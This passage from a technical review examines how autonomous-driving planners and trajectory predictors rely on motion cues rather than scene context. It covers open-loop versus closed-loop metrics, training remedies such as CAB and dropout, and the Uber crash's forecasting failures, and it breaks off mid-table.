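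Adding images to ego status reduces OmniDrive's error by 3 centimetres, Impromptu-VLA's by 6 and PixelPilot's by 60. PixelPilot draws its path on the camera image and converts it to metres afterwards, so a speed reading doesn't translate directly into a path. All three planners have nearly the same error with both inputs, so the usual benchmark score doesn't show how much each one gains from images.

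PixelPilot's error of 0.90 metres without images partly reflects poor use of ego status, however, since Ego-MLP reaches 0.35 metres from ego status. Tang and colleagues also appear to have masked the inputs of trained models instead of retraining them. If so, the errors with only one input are probably inflated because the models weren't trained on masked data. The reversal between PixelPilot and the other two models is stronger evidence than the exact figures.

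### Better scores and worse driving

All the distance errors so far come from open-loop tests. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Both tests are scored from 0 to 100. The open-loop score reflects how closely an eight-second plan matches the human driver's path, and the closed-loop score reflects safety, progress and comfort when the planner drives. These planners receive a map and tracked objects instead of images. The closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which other vehicles react to the car.

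| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network with ego status and the centre line of the route | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Network with map and road users | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Network with a picture of the scene, no ego status | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rule for following a lane and keeping a safe gap | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | IDM with several candidate paths, tested in simulation | 42 | 92 |

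PDM-Open receives no information about other road users, yet it matches the human driver's path best. In closed loop, it does worse than IDM, a rule more than twenty years old. Its small errors add up as it drives, and in one illustrated scene it runs off the road. PlanCNN has the best closed-loop score of the purely learned planners, and Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be because it doesn't receive ego status as input. It also differs from the others in further ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that is the reason.

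A more direct test varied the inputs to PDM-Open itself. With only the current ego status, the model scored 69 in open loop and 51 in closed loop. Adding two seconds of motion history raised the open-loop score to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score to 38. Earlier studies of imitation learning found the same pattern of causal confusion.

But shortcuts don't explain all of the disagreement. IDM loses open-loop points if it picks a different lane from the human driver, even when both lanes are fine. The simulator's controller also uses only the first two seconds of a plan, while the open-loop score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues exploited this by adding a learned correction to PDM-Closed that changes only the later part of the path. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

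Over the eight seconds of this test, ego status alone is no longer enough, and a planner also needs some information about the scene. Removing the centre line of the route lowered PDM-Open's open-loop score from 86 to 72.

Later comparisons also show that distance error is a poor predictor of driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. UniAD had the lowest distance error but the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.89, despite a larger distance error. Planners with lower distance errors tended to have slightly better driving scores (rank correlation −0.36), but seven planners are too few to distinguish this from chance.

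An open-loop score that counts collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress matched closed-loop driving much better than distance error did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It still overrated SafeDrive, a cautious planner that came third on this score but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly is penalised. The problem therefore lies largely with distance error and less with open-loop testing itself.

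The choice of recordings also matters. AD-MLP's failure on Bench2Drive could be due to the more varied driving or to the closed-loop test. *DriveE2E* (2025) helps to separate these causes by testing planners in both open loop and closed loop on the same varied scenarios. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop distance error of the five planners and also drove worst in closed loop, completing only 1% of its runs successfully. So even an open-loop test can reveal the weakness of a planner without cameras if the driving is varied enough.

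*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cautions that closed-loop scores depend on the simulator and the controller, and recommends using at least one open-loop test and one closed-loop test.

### What carries over to predictors of other vehicles

Part of the evidence from planners applies directly to trajectory predictors. Both kinds of model learn from recordings in which current motion explains most of the path over the next few seconds, and researchers usually score both by their average distance from a recorded path. Ego-MLP's result resembles that of the blind Trajectron++, which nearly matched the full model over the first three seconds. Researchers could also use the planner tests on predictors. They could give a predictor a false speed for the target agent and check whether the map and the neighbours reduce the resulting error, or check whether its internal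 features represent a queue of cars and whether the forecast depends on that information.

The shortcut is probably stronger in planners, though. A planner has an exact speed reading but must extract the scene from pixels, whereas a predictor has only an estimate of the target agent's speed and receives the map and neighbours in a much more usable form. The planner also receives a command that indicates whether the car is about to turn. A predictor has no such hint about another driver's intentions, and it usually forecasts six or eight seconds ahead instead of three, so it has more to gain from the scene. A figure such as VAD's 9-centimetre loss without images is therefore weak evidence of how much a predictor would lose without its map.

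The mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores applies only partly to predictors. Errors in forecasting another car don't build up through the model's own driving, as PDM-Open's do. A planner may also be right to choose a different lane from the human driver, but forecasting the wrong lane for another car is always an error. Distance error is therefore a fairer measure for predictors than for planners, although it doesn't show how much a forecast helps the planner that uses it.

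Even crude forecasts were useful in nuPlan. PDM-Closed assumes that every other road user keeps its present velocity, and removing these forecasts lowered its closed-loop score from 92 to 86. The simulated vehicles stay closer to the centre of their lanes and drive more passively than real ones, so this assumption may work better in simulation than on the road.

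## Training methods that push predictors to use the scene

If a predictor neglects the map and the neighbours because of how it was trained, a different training method should improve its forecasts with the same network and recordings. Corrective training therefore also tests whether the scene contains useful information that ordinary training misses. If forecasts improve, it probably does, but a new method can also improve them for unrelated reasons, such as making better use of motion cues.

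### How CAB works

Ben-Younes and colleagues designed CAB to make Trajectron++ rely more on context without adding any weights to the network. Trajectron++ assigns a probability to each category of behaviour, *z*, then predicts paths for each category. CAB pushes these probabilities away from the ones the network would assign from motion cues alone.

The network processes each training case twice. In the full pass it receives the motion *X* and the context *C*. In the blind pass, the same network receives *X* and a blank context *C̃*. Training then lowers this loss:

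*L* = *L*₀(*X*, *C*) + *λ* *L*₀(*X*, *C̃*) − *λ*ₖₗ *D*ₖₗ[*p*(*z* | *X*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *X*, *C̃*)].

The first term, *L*₀(*X*, *C*), is the ordinary Trajectron++ loss, mainly the negative log-likelihood of the recorded path. It also trains the network to choose the same category as a helper network that receives the recorded future during training.

The second term applies the same loss to the blind pass, which keeps the blind forecast close to the best forecast possible from motion alone.

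The third term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*ₖₗ, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the full forecast differs more from the blind one. Ben-Younes and colleagues chose the weights *λ* = 1 and *λ*ₖₗ = 5 using validation data.

In the earlier traffic-light example, a blind model gives each steady car a 1-in-11 chance of stopping. If the full pass uses a red light to raise this to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.091) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.909), or about 1.84. If it uses a green light to rule out a stop, the divergence is only about 0.10, because the blind model already gave the car a 10-in-11 chance of driving on.

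CAB backpropagates the divergence term only through the full pass. Otherwise, training could increase the divergence by making the blind forecast worse without improving the full one. The two passes share weights, so these updates still affect the blind forecast, but the second term counteracts any damage.

Ben-Younes and colleagues compare categories rather than paths because reliably estimating the divergence between path distributions would take a very large number of samples. The categories also represent decisions, such as stopping or driving on, and leave out small variations in how a driver carries them out.

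A large divergence doesn't guarantee that the forecast uses the scene. The decoder, which turns categories into paths, also receives the context. It could learn to decode category 3 as driving on when there is a map, and category 7 as driving on when the map is blank. The category probabilities would then differ completely between the two passes, but the predicted paths would be the same. The method can therefore be judged only by the accuracy of its forecasts.

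### Reweight and RUBiZ

The same study tests two alternatives adapted from work on language and visual question answering. Both use a blind pass but no divergence term.

Reweight adds an extra loss that gives more weight to cases the blind pass predicts badly. If *b* is the probability density that the blind pass gives to the recorded path, the weight is σ(−ln *b*) = 1 / (1 + *b*), where σ is the sigmoid function. A case with *b* = 9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with *b* = 0.01 gets 0.99. The weight can't exceed 1, and the ordinary loss still counts every case equally, so if both losses are averaged in the same way, no case counts more than twice as much as another.

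RUBiZ instead blends the full and blind forecasts during training. It rescales each pass's raw score for each category to between 0 and 1, multiplies the two passes' scores together and converts the products into probabilities. If the blind pass favours the right category, the blend does too, so the full pass has less to correct. The gradient is larger when the blind pass is wrong, and the full pass then has to learn the answer from the scene.

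The formula also makes the blend much flatter than an ordinary forecast. Because the products lie between 0 and 1, no category in the blend can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. RUBiZ therefore changes more about training than the emphasis on hard cases.

Ben-Younes and colleagues report these results on nuScenes at six seconds, with distances in metres:

| Model | ADE, most likely path | Off-road rate, most likely path | ADE, whole distribution | Off-road rate, whole distribution | FDE, hardest 1% |
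|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 3.65 | 23% | 4.15 | 29% | 13.12 |
| Reweight | 3.14 | 17% | 3.71 | 19% | 14.00 |
| RUBiZ | 3.04 | 11% | 3.68 | 17% | 13.42 |
| CAB | 2.90 | 13% | 3.41 | 20% | 12.13 |

CAB lowers the ADE of the most likely path by 0.75 metres, or 21%, and makes successive forecasts steadier. RUBiZ's predicted paths stay on the road slightly more often than CAB's but are less accurate.

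### How much of the gain comes from the scene

Ben-Younes and colleagues conclude that it works to push a model away from its blind forecast, the one it makes without scene context. But HalentNet without any context, the best blind model, has an error of 3.17 metres, so a change of training method can produce 0.48 metres of CAB's 0.75-metre improvement without any information about the scene. Only the improvement beyond the best blind model is evidence that context helps. That improvement is 0.27 metres for CAB, 0.13 for RUBiZ and 0.03 for Reweight, and chance differences between training runs may contribute to these figures.

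The timing of the gain also suggests that CAB makes better use of motion. It lowers the ADE at two seconds from 0.39 metres to 0.34, or 13%, although the map and the neighbours made no difference to Trajectron++ at that horizon and seldom matter much so early in a prediction.

Perhaps the clearest warning is that CAB improves predictions least in the hardest cases, where context helped Trajectron++ most. Context reduced the final error of Trajectron++ by 17% in the hardest 1% of cases and by 4% overall. CAB reduces it by a further 8% in the hardest 1% and by 23% overall, from 10.45 metres to 8.02. In the hardest 3% the reduction is 5%, so it must be about 24% in the other 97%.

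The improvement in the hardest cases may be due to chance, because the 0.99-metre gap is smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 metres estimated earlier for these 90 cases. Reweight did worse than Trajectron++ on the hardest cases even though it gives extra weight to cases that motion cues predict badly, but that difference may also be due to chance.

Other results in the study do point to better use of the scene. Reweight and blind HalentNet have nearly the same ADE, but 17% of Reweight's most likely paths leave the road, compared with 27% of blind HalentNet's. Two models that rely equally on motion could still differ in this way, because a constant-velocity model, which uses no map, has an off-road rate of only 14%. But that model is far less accurate, and a blind model seems less likely to match Reweight on both accuracy and staying on the road.

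CAB's ADE is 0.72 metres lower than blind HalentNet's over the whole distribution, but only 0.27 metres lower for the most likely path. Some of the larger margin comes from HalentNet's wide spread of forecasts. HalentNet's ADE is 0.96 metres higher over the whole distribution than for its most likely path, while CAB's is 0.51 metres higher. A model can lower its average error by spreading its forecasts less, without making more use of the scene.

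The best control would be to train CAB with each vehicle's map and neighbours replaced by those of another vehicle chosen at random. The network, the loss and the amount of training would stay the same, but the context would contain no information about the vehicle being predicted. Any gain that remained after the swap would come from better fitting, and the difference between this version and the real CAB would measure what CAB gets from the scene. Each version would need several training runs.

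Setting *λ*ₖₗ to zero would test whether the divergence term is responsible for CAB's gain, because it would remove that term but keep the blind pass and its loss. The study doesn't report this control. The blind pass could help by itself, because it trains the network to forecast from motion alone. Reweight and RUBiZ, which have a blind pass but no divergence term, achieve 68% and 81% of CAB's gain in ADE.

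CAB is therefore moderate evidence that Trajectron++ had missed useful information in the scene. It is stronger evidence that Trajectron++ was poorly trained in general, which makes its neglect of context weaker evidence about other predictors.

### When extrapolation is right

In most driving, a good forecast should stay close to the blind one, but CAB's divergence term always pushes the model's forecast away from it, even when nothing in the scene justifies a difference.

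Suppose a steady car has a green light and the full pass wrongly gives it a 90% chance of stopping. The divergence is 1.84, the same as for the correct forecast at a red light. Compared with a confident forecast that the car drives on, this wrong forecast raises the negative log-likelihood by 2.30 and the divergence by about 1.75. If the loss had only these two terms, any weight above 1.3 on the divergence would give the wrong forecast a lower loss.

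CAB's weight is 5, but its loss also trains the category probabilities to match those of the helper network, which discourages this mistake. Tuning the weights on validation data should also prevent a setting that makes ordinary forecasts worse. CAB's average scores show no such damage. Its ADE after one second, when extrapolation is usually right, is 0.12 metres, compared with 0.13 for Trajectron++.

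RUBiZ does seem to lose some accuracy in this way. Its ADE after one second is 0.18 metres, more than a third higher than Trajectron++'s, and it does better only from three seconds onwards. Trajectron++ might therefore suit a planner that has to react to a car just ahead better.

An average can also hide worse predictions for a minority of steady drivers. A direct test would select vehicles that kept their speed and heading and measure how often CAB wrongly predicts a stop or turn.

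A more selective approach pushes forecasts apart only when the change to the scene should matter. *CarPLAN* (2026) describes how PLUTO, a planner for the car's own path, does this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent some pairs of scenes differently. PLUTO alters scenes by, for example, removing the vehicle in front or inverting the traffic lights. A driver would probably act differently after those changes, whereas blanking the whole context may not affect what a car should do on an open road. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which changes matter.

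### Hiding the motion cues

A simpler remedy is to hide some of the motion cues during training, so that the network has to rely on other inputs to predict the recorded path. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes an early planner trained this way on about 60 days of driving. In half of the training examples, the network received the car's current position but none of its past positions. This was meant to prevent causal confusion, such as learning to stop for a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down.

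In a direct test of scene use, the final model behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and in 20 more with and without other vehicles. Every version tested included the dropout of past motion, so the experiments can't show how much the dropout contributed, but it wasn't enough by itself. Without the other additions, the model stopped for signs and red lights but hit a parked car in about half of the relevant tests, and it never recovered after the researchers moved it off course.

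The final version hit the parked car in about 10% of tests. Its training also included artificially disturbed paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. On some examples, training used only those penalties, not the recorded path. These penalties directly push the network to learn where the road and the other vehicles are. A trajectory predictor could be trained with them too, but real drivers sometimes leave the road or collide, and a predictor should be able to forecast that.

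Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, isolated the effect of dropout. Their planner, PlanTF, encodes each part of the car's current state separately. During training it randomly drops speed, acceleration and steering but always keeps position and heading. When it drives, it receives everything. These are its scores in ordinary nuPlan scenes, where higher is better:

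| Input about the car itself | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of past motion | 90 | 61 | 60 |
| Current position and heading only | 81 | 86 | 79 |
| Full current state | 89 | 83 | 75 |
| Full current state, with dropout | 87 | 86 | 81 |

Dropout raises both closed-loop scores and slightly lowers the open-loop score. It also makes the planned path less sensitive to the car's own state. Without dropout, changing the steering input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians sent the planned path off the road in one left turn. The gains are somewhat uncertain because what appears to be the same model without dropout scores 75 in reactive traffic in this comparison but 77.5 elsewhere in the study.

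These gains may not carry over to predictors. Dropout helps a planner partly by stopping it from copying its own past actions, and a predictor of other cars has no past actions of its own to copy. The open-loop score is more relevant to predictors, and the planner with two seconds of past motion scored best on it. When dropout removes the target agent's speed, the network also can't recover it from the map, so heavy dropout could make a predictor less precise about speed, which it can normally estimate well.

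Even for planners, the benefit of hiding motion cues depends on the rest of the training. In *CarPlanner* (2025), randomly hiding past positions and current speed from a planner raised its closed-loop score from 91.5 to 92.7 under imitation learning, but lowered it from 94.1 to 89.5 under reinforcement learning. The drop apparently occurred because the network could no longer estimate well how good its situation was. In *DriveMLP*, motion inputs also helped a planner trained by reinforcement learning. If practice in a simulator already removes the shortcut, hiding the motion cues only takes away useful information.

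### Deleting neighbours during training

For predictors that respond to the wrong neighbours, the remedy is to teach them which ones to ignore. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on Waymo scenes from which they had randomly deleted some of the agents that the benchmark doesn't ask models to forecast. They tried deletion probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and found that 0.1 worked best. They then tested the models by deleting all the irrelevant agents:

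| Agents deleted in training | minADE, original scene | minADE, irrelevant agents deleted | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m |
| Any, at random | 0.948 m | 0.988 m | 0.209 m |
| Stationary ones only, at random | 0.819 m | 0.837 m | 0.183 m |

Deleting stationary agents during training made the model 9% more accurate in unaltered scenes and less sensitive to deletions. Deleting agents of any kind also reduced this sensitivity but made forecasts 5% less accurate. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that stationary agents are better to delete because they are less likely to matter to the target agent.

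Deleting an agent that affected another car's path can strengthen a predictor's reliance on motion cues. If training removes a slow lorry but keeps the recorded path of the car that braked behind it, the network has to predict the braking from something else, often the fact that the car was already slowing down. Even deleting stationary agents carries this risk, because some of them are cars waiting in a queue.

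Human labels can avoid the problem. Roelofs and colleagues added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data and deleted only agents that no labeller had marked as relevant. The error in unaltered scenes fell from 0.395 metres to 0.373, and the average change after a deletion fell from 0.150 metres to 0.138. As a share of the original error, however, the change fell only from 38% to 37%, so by that measure the model depended on irrelevant neighbours almost as much as before.

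Accuracy improved even though the training deletions added no new facts about the road or the drivers, so some of the original model's error must have come from what it had learned about neighbours. Deletion also gives the network more varied training scenes, which tends to reduce overfitting of any kind.

An alternative is to remove misleading objects while the network runs, without retraining it. Guo and colleagues propose this for the car's own planner, using their CADET audit to find those objects. But removing objects can't make a network use a stop line that it never learned to use.

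### Separating motion from the scene

Some designers change the network itself. Tang and colleagues designed AdaptiveAD, a camera-based planner, so that it would not rely on the car's own speed and acceleration before learning to interpret the images. One branch interprets the scene without these measurements, and another plans mostly from them. A final module weighs the two branches' proposals against each other.

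On nuScenes, the full design has an average distance error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for the researchers' own reimplementation of VAD. But it runs slightly slower, at 3.0 frames per second instead of 3.4.

Separating the branches did not by itself make the paths more accurate. When Tang and colleagues added the second branch to their baseline, the distance error rose from 0.57 metres to 0.62, although the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. They attribute the larger error to motion blur, because the scene branch could no longer use the car's movement to align successive images. Training that branch to imitate the other branch's representation of the scene brought the error back down to 0.58 metres. The rest of the improvement came from giving the final module a summary of the scene and training mapping and planning to agree.

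Tang and colleagues also gave both planners false speeds. These are the average distance errors:

| Reported speed | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Halved | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| Raised by half | 3.22 m | 2.74 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

They conclude that AdaptiveAD relies much less on ego status. For the first three false speeds, the difference is modest: AdaptiveAD's error rises by 13 to 27% fewer metres than VAD's, and relative to each planner's normal error, the rise is about the same. A reported speed of zero makes AdaptiveAD's error almost nine times as large. The difference is large at 100 metres per second, but no car in the data could have been going that fast, and a simple check on the speed reading would catch the false value.

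In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD's driving score was 49.5 with the correct speed, against 44.4 for VAD. With a reported speed of zero, both scores fell by about 30 points, to 19.9 and 14.6. Separate branches evidently don't prevent the final module from relying heavily on the branch that has the speed.

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task by cause instead of by input. Fixed rules first compute the path the car would take if there were no other road users. This path follows the centre of the lane along the planned route, starting at the car's current speed and adjusting for speed limits and bends. One part of the network learns to predict this path, and another learns how the human driver's path differed from it. That difference should mostly reflect the other road users.

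This makes the map much harder to neglect, because the first part can match its training target only by inferring where the lanes go. The differences also help identify informative recordings. On an empty road, the human driver stays close to the rule-based path, while a large difference suggests that the driver was reacting to something. Wei and colleagues report strong performance after using this measure to select 20% of the human driving data. ResAD, an earlier planner they describe, instead learns the difference between the human path and one that continues the car's current motion.

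A predictor could use a similar division, but it isn't given the other driver's route. It would need a rule-based path for each lane the driver might take, and would still have to predict which lane the driver will choose. The rule-based paths would also be wrong for a driver who speeds or cuts a corner, so the second part would have to correct for that as well as for the neighbours.

Newer predictors still have trouble with the cases that these remedies are meant to fix. *SWIFT* (2026) presents a predictor that models how traffic flows through the whole scene, and reports better accuracy than leading methods on nuScenes and two other datasets. It acknowledges that the predictor is weak at handling sudden changes of intention that don't show in a vehicle's recent motion.

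## What the findings mean for trust in predictors on the road

Sudden changes of intention are rare, so a predictor can miss most of them and still have a low average error. Yet good forecasts matter most to a planner in these cases. Ben-Younes and colleagues give an example from the hardest 1% of their test cases, in which a car has to stop because the vehicles ahead of it have stopped. Trajectron++ extrapolates the car's past motion, and several of its predicted paths run through those vehicles. A planner that relied on these paths would place the car well past the queue when it had actually stopped at the back.

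In another hard case, a car turns and several of its predicted paths leave the road. Such a path may do no harm if it leads away from the self-driving car, but if it crosses the self-driving car's lane, the planner may brake for a car that will not enter that lane.

When a predictor neglects the scene, its mistakes are also harder to investigate. Engineers who use an attribution method to find out why it forecast a stop will learn that it did so because the car had already started to brake. That explanation describes the model accurately, but the engineers still won't know whether the model would react in time to a red light or a queue.

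### How early a forecast settles

As a vehicle approaches a future position, a predictor forecasts that position repeatedly, first from 6 seconds ahead and finally from half a second ahead. Ben-Younes and colleagues introduced two measures that show how early these forecasts become accurate and how much they fluctuate, which ADE and FDE don't show.

Dispersion is the standard deviation of the successive forecasts around their average position. Convergence-to-range is the longest lead time from which all forecasts stay within a chosen distance τ of the true position:

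C(τ) = max {T′ : the forecast made *t* seconds ahead is within τ of the truth, for every *t* ≤ T′}.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes steadily for four seconds and comes to rest at a stop line. The table shows how far past the line two predictors place the car at that moment.

| Forecast made | Constant velocity | Predictor that uses the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before | 20 m | 4 m |
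| 5 s before | 20 m | 3 m |
| 4 s before | 20 m | 2 m |
| 3 s before | 11.25 m | 1 m |
| 2 s before | 5 m | 1 m |
| 1 s before | 1.25 m | 0 m |

With a margin of 5 metres, convergence is 2 seconds for constant velocity and 6 seconds for the other predictor. Their dispersions are 7.7 and 1.3 metres respectively. A single forecast outside the margin can sharply lower the convergence score. If the second predictor's forecast from 3 seconds ahead had been 6 metres out, its score would have dropped to 2 seconds, however good its earlier forecasts were.

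The study's printed formula for dispersion differs slightly from the calculation in the example. It takes the standard deviation of the forecasts' distances from their average, which would give 2.9 metres for constant velocity here. The example follows the study's description in words, which seems to fit the published values better.

Dispersion is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy. A model that always placed the car 20 metres past the line would have zero dispersion. A predictor should also revise its forecast when a driver changes their mind, so some dispersion is desirable.

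Ben-Younes and colleagues report these averages on nuScenes. They give no unit for convergence, but the values fit seconds.

| Model | Convergence, 20 cm | Convergence, 1 m | Convergence, 5 m | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.53 | 1.82 | 4.16 | 3.33 |
| Physics oracle | 0.55 | 1.91 | 4.38 | 2.99 |
| CoverNet | 0.15 | 0.93 | 3.50 | 4.06 |
| Trajectron++ blind | 1.00 | 2.11 | 4.17 | 3.65 |
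| Trajectron++ with context | 0.98 | 2.11 | 4.22 | 3.55 |
| HalentNet blind | 1.03 | 2.28 | 4.59 | 2.85 |
| HalentNet with context | 0.90 | 2.07 | 4.26 | 3.23 |
| CAB | 1.12 | 2.45 | 4.74 | 2.61 |

Trajectron++ performs almost the same on all four scores with and without context. With a margin of 5 metres, it settles 0.05 seconds earlier when it has the map and the neighbours, and a car at 10 metres per second travels half a metre in that time. Even constant velocity settles only 0.06 seconds later than the full model. With the smaller margins, Trajectron++ does clearly better than constant velocity, with or without context.

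CAB settles about half a second earlier than Trajectron++ at the 5-metre margin, which would be useful to a planner. Blind HalentNet achieves about 70% of that gain without scene context, so most of the gain could come from better use of motion cues. These averages cover every vehicle in the test, including the many that drive steadily. They may hide earlier warnings for the few that brake or turn, since context helped Trajectron++ most in its hardest cases.

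### Prediction error and driving performance

A forecast only matters on the road if it changes what the self-driving car does. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in a traffic simulator. RVO is a simple planner that looks a short time ahead and treats each forecast as certain, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and for how other road users react. Both planners controlled only the car's speed, and a standard algorithm steered. Each predictor's driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness over 50 scenarios.

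Tran and colleagues first measured each predictor's ADE on recordings from the simulator and found no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, larger errors tended to go with better driving, though the researchers dismiss this as chance. When they measured ADE while each predictor was helping to drive the car, lower errors went with better driving.

They explain the difference by noting that a forecast can change what happens. Suppose a predictor forecasts that an oncoming car will give way, so the self-driving car pulls out. The other driver brakes, and the forecast comes true. In a recording where the self-driving car waited, the other driver carried on, so the same forecast counts as an error.

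Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance to this effect with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT. Their figures imply a correlation between closed-loop error and driving score of about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight predictors, the DESPOT correlation could easily be due to chance.

A predictor's running time also matters. The next table shows driving scores with DESPOT when the simulation ran in real time and when it ran 30 times slower to give the planner more time to compute.

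| Predictor | Scene context used | Time per forecast | Score, real time | Score, 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | None | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | None | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | Neighbours | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | Map and neighbours | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | Map and neighbours | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |

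When the planner runs in real time, it drives best with the constant-velocity predictor, which leaves it the most time to search for a good action. But even when the planner has 30 times as long, the three predictors without scene context score higher than the three with it. The gaps are small, and the simulated road users follow a motion model that may be simpler than human behaviour. Still, using the scene can evidently give a predictor an advantage that doesn't lead to better driving.

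Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested newer predictors with two planners in nuPlan, on 50 scenes chosen because the self-driving car and another road user had to interact. One planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable path for each road user. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, which prepares separate plans for different possible futures but starts them all identically, so it can delay its choice until the situation is clearer. The prediction errors below are for the best of six predicted paths, measured during the simulation, and the driving scores run from 0 to 1.

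| Predictor | minADE | Collisions, MPCC | Score, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC | Score, RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Simple physics, no scene | 1.52 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

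With MPCC, the physics predictor matches the best learned predictors on driving score, although it has more collisions. With RBMPCC, it has the lowest score. Its collision rate is no worse than most, but the car drives more slowly and less smoothly than with any other predictor. A predictor that ignores the scene may therefore do little harm with a planner that can't use better forecasts, and the harm may appear as slower, less smooth driving instead of crashes.

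Among the learned predictors, accuracy is a poor guide to driving performance. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger error, but it drives better when paired with RBMPCC. However, the difference in collisions is tiny. MTR-Mini had one in 50 scenes (2%) and MTR had four (8%).

Bouzidi and colleagues also found that unstable forecasts seemed to harm MPCC. AutoBot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, and MPCC drove worst with the two versions of AutoBot. Tran and colleagues, however, found only a weak link between stability and driving performance. The two studies used different planners, and a planner that commits to one path is affected more when that path keeps changing. In their review of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues list stability and computing time among what existing benchmarks overlook.

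### When even perfect forecasts don't help

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on nuPlan, giving planners the true futures of other road users (*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*). PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did best in the earlier comparison by Dauner and colleagues, scored 92.84 out of 100 with constant-velocity forecasts and 93.80 with perfect ones. A better predictor could therefore raise this planner's score on this benchmark by at most about one point, however well it used the map.

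Without any forecasts, PDM-Closed scored 41.07. Dauner and colleagues had found a much smaller drop, to 86. The results may differ because "no forecast" means different things in the two studies. A planner that still treats other cars as obstacles at their present positions would lose fewer points than one that ignores them.

Planners that learn from data gained little from perfect forecasts either, and one of them, DTPP, got worse, its score falling from 64.54 to 53.65. In one scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when given the true future but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. Perhaps DTPP had learned to evaluate plans alongside its own imperfect forecasts, and perfect ones were too different from those it was trained with.

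Most scenes in the nuPlan benchmark involve little interaction, which limits what a forecast can add. *Driving is a Game* (2025) also reports that the simulator's reactive cars follow a simple rule for keeping a safe gap, and that assuming constant velocity predicts their motion much better than learned models do. A predictor that has learned how people drive is at a disadvantage in such traffic.

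Other evidence favours learned predictors. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares planning with a learned predictor and planning with a rule that assumes constant speed and turning rate. The learned predictor was much more accurate and significantly improved planning. In their study of planning benchmarks, Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures both fell as models of one design grew. This relationship did not hold across different designs.

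A lower error is therefore a reasonable sign of progress within one family of models, but a weak basis for choosing between families. It can also be misleading when measured on a planner's own path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that plans by VaVAM, the video-based planner, were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in runs that it completed (2.0 metres).

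### The 2018 Uber crash and later recalls

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "did not correctly predict her path".

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system first assigned each object a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, which usually determined a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to travel along that lane. The system combined the goal with the object's past positions to generate possible paths, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary.

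| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
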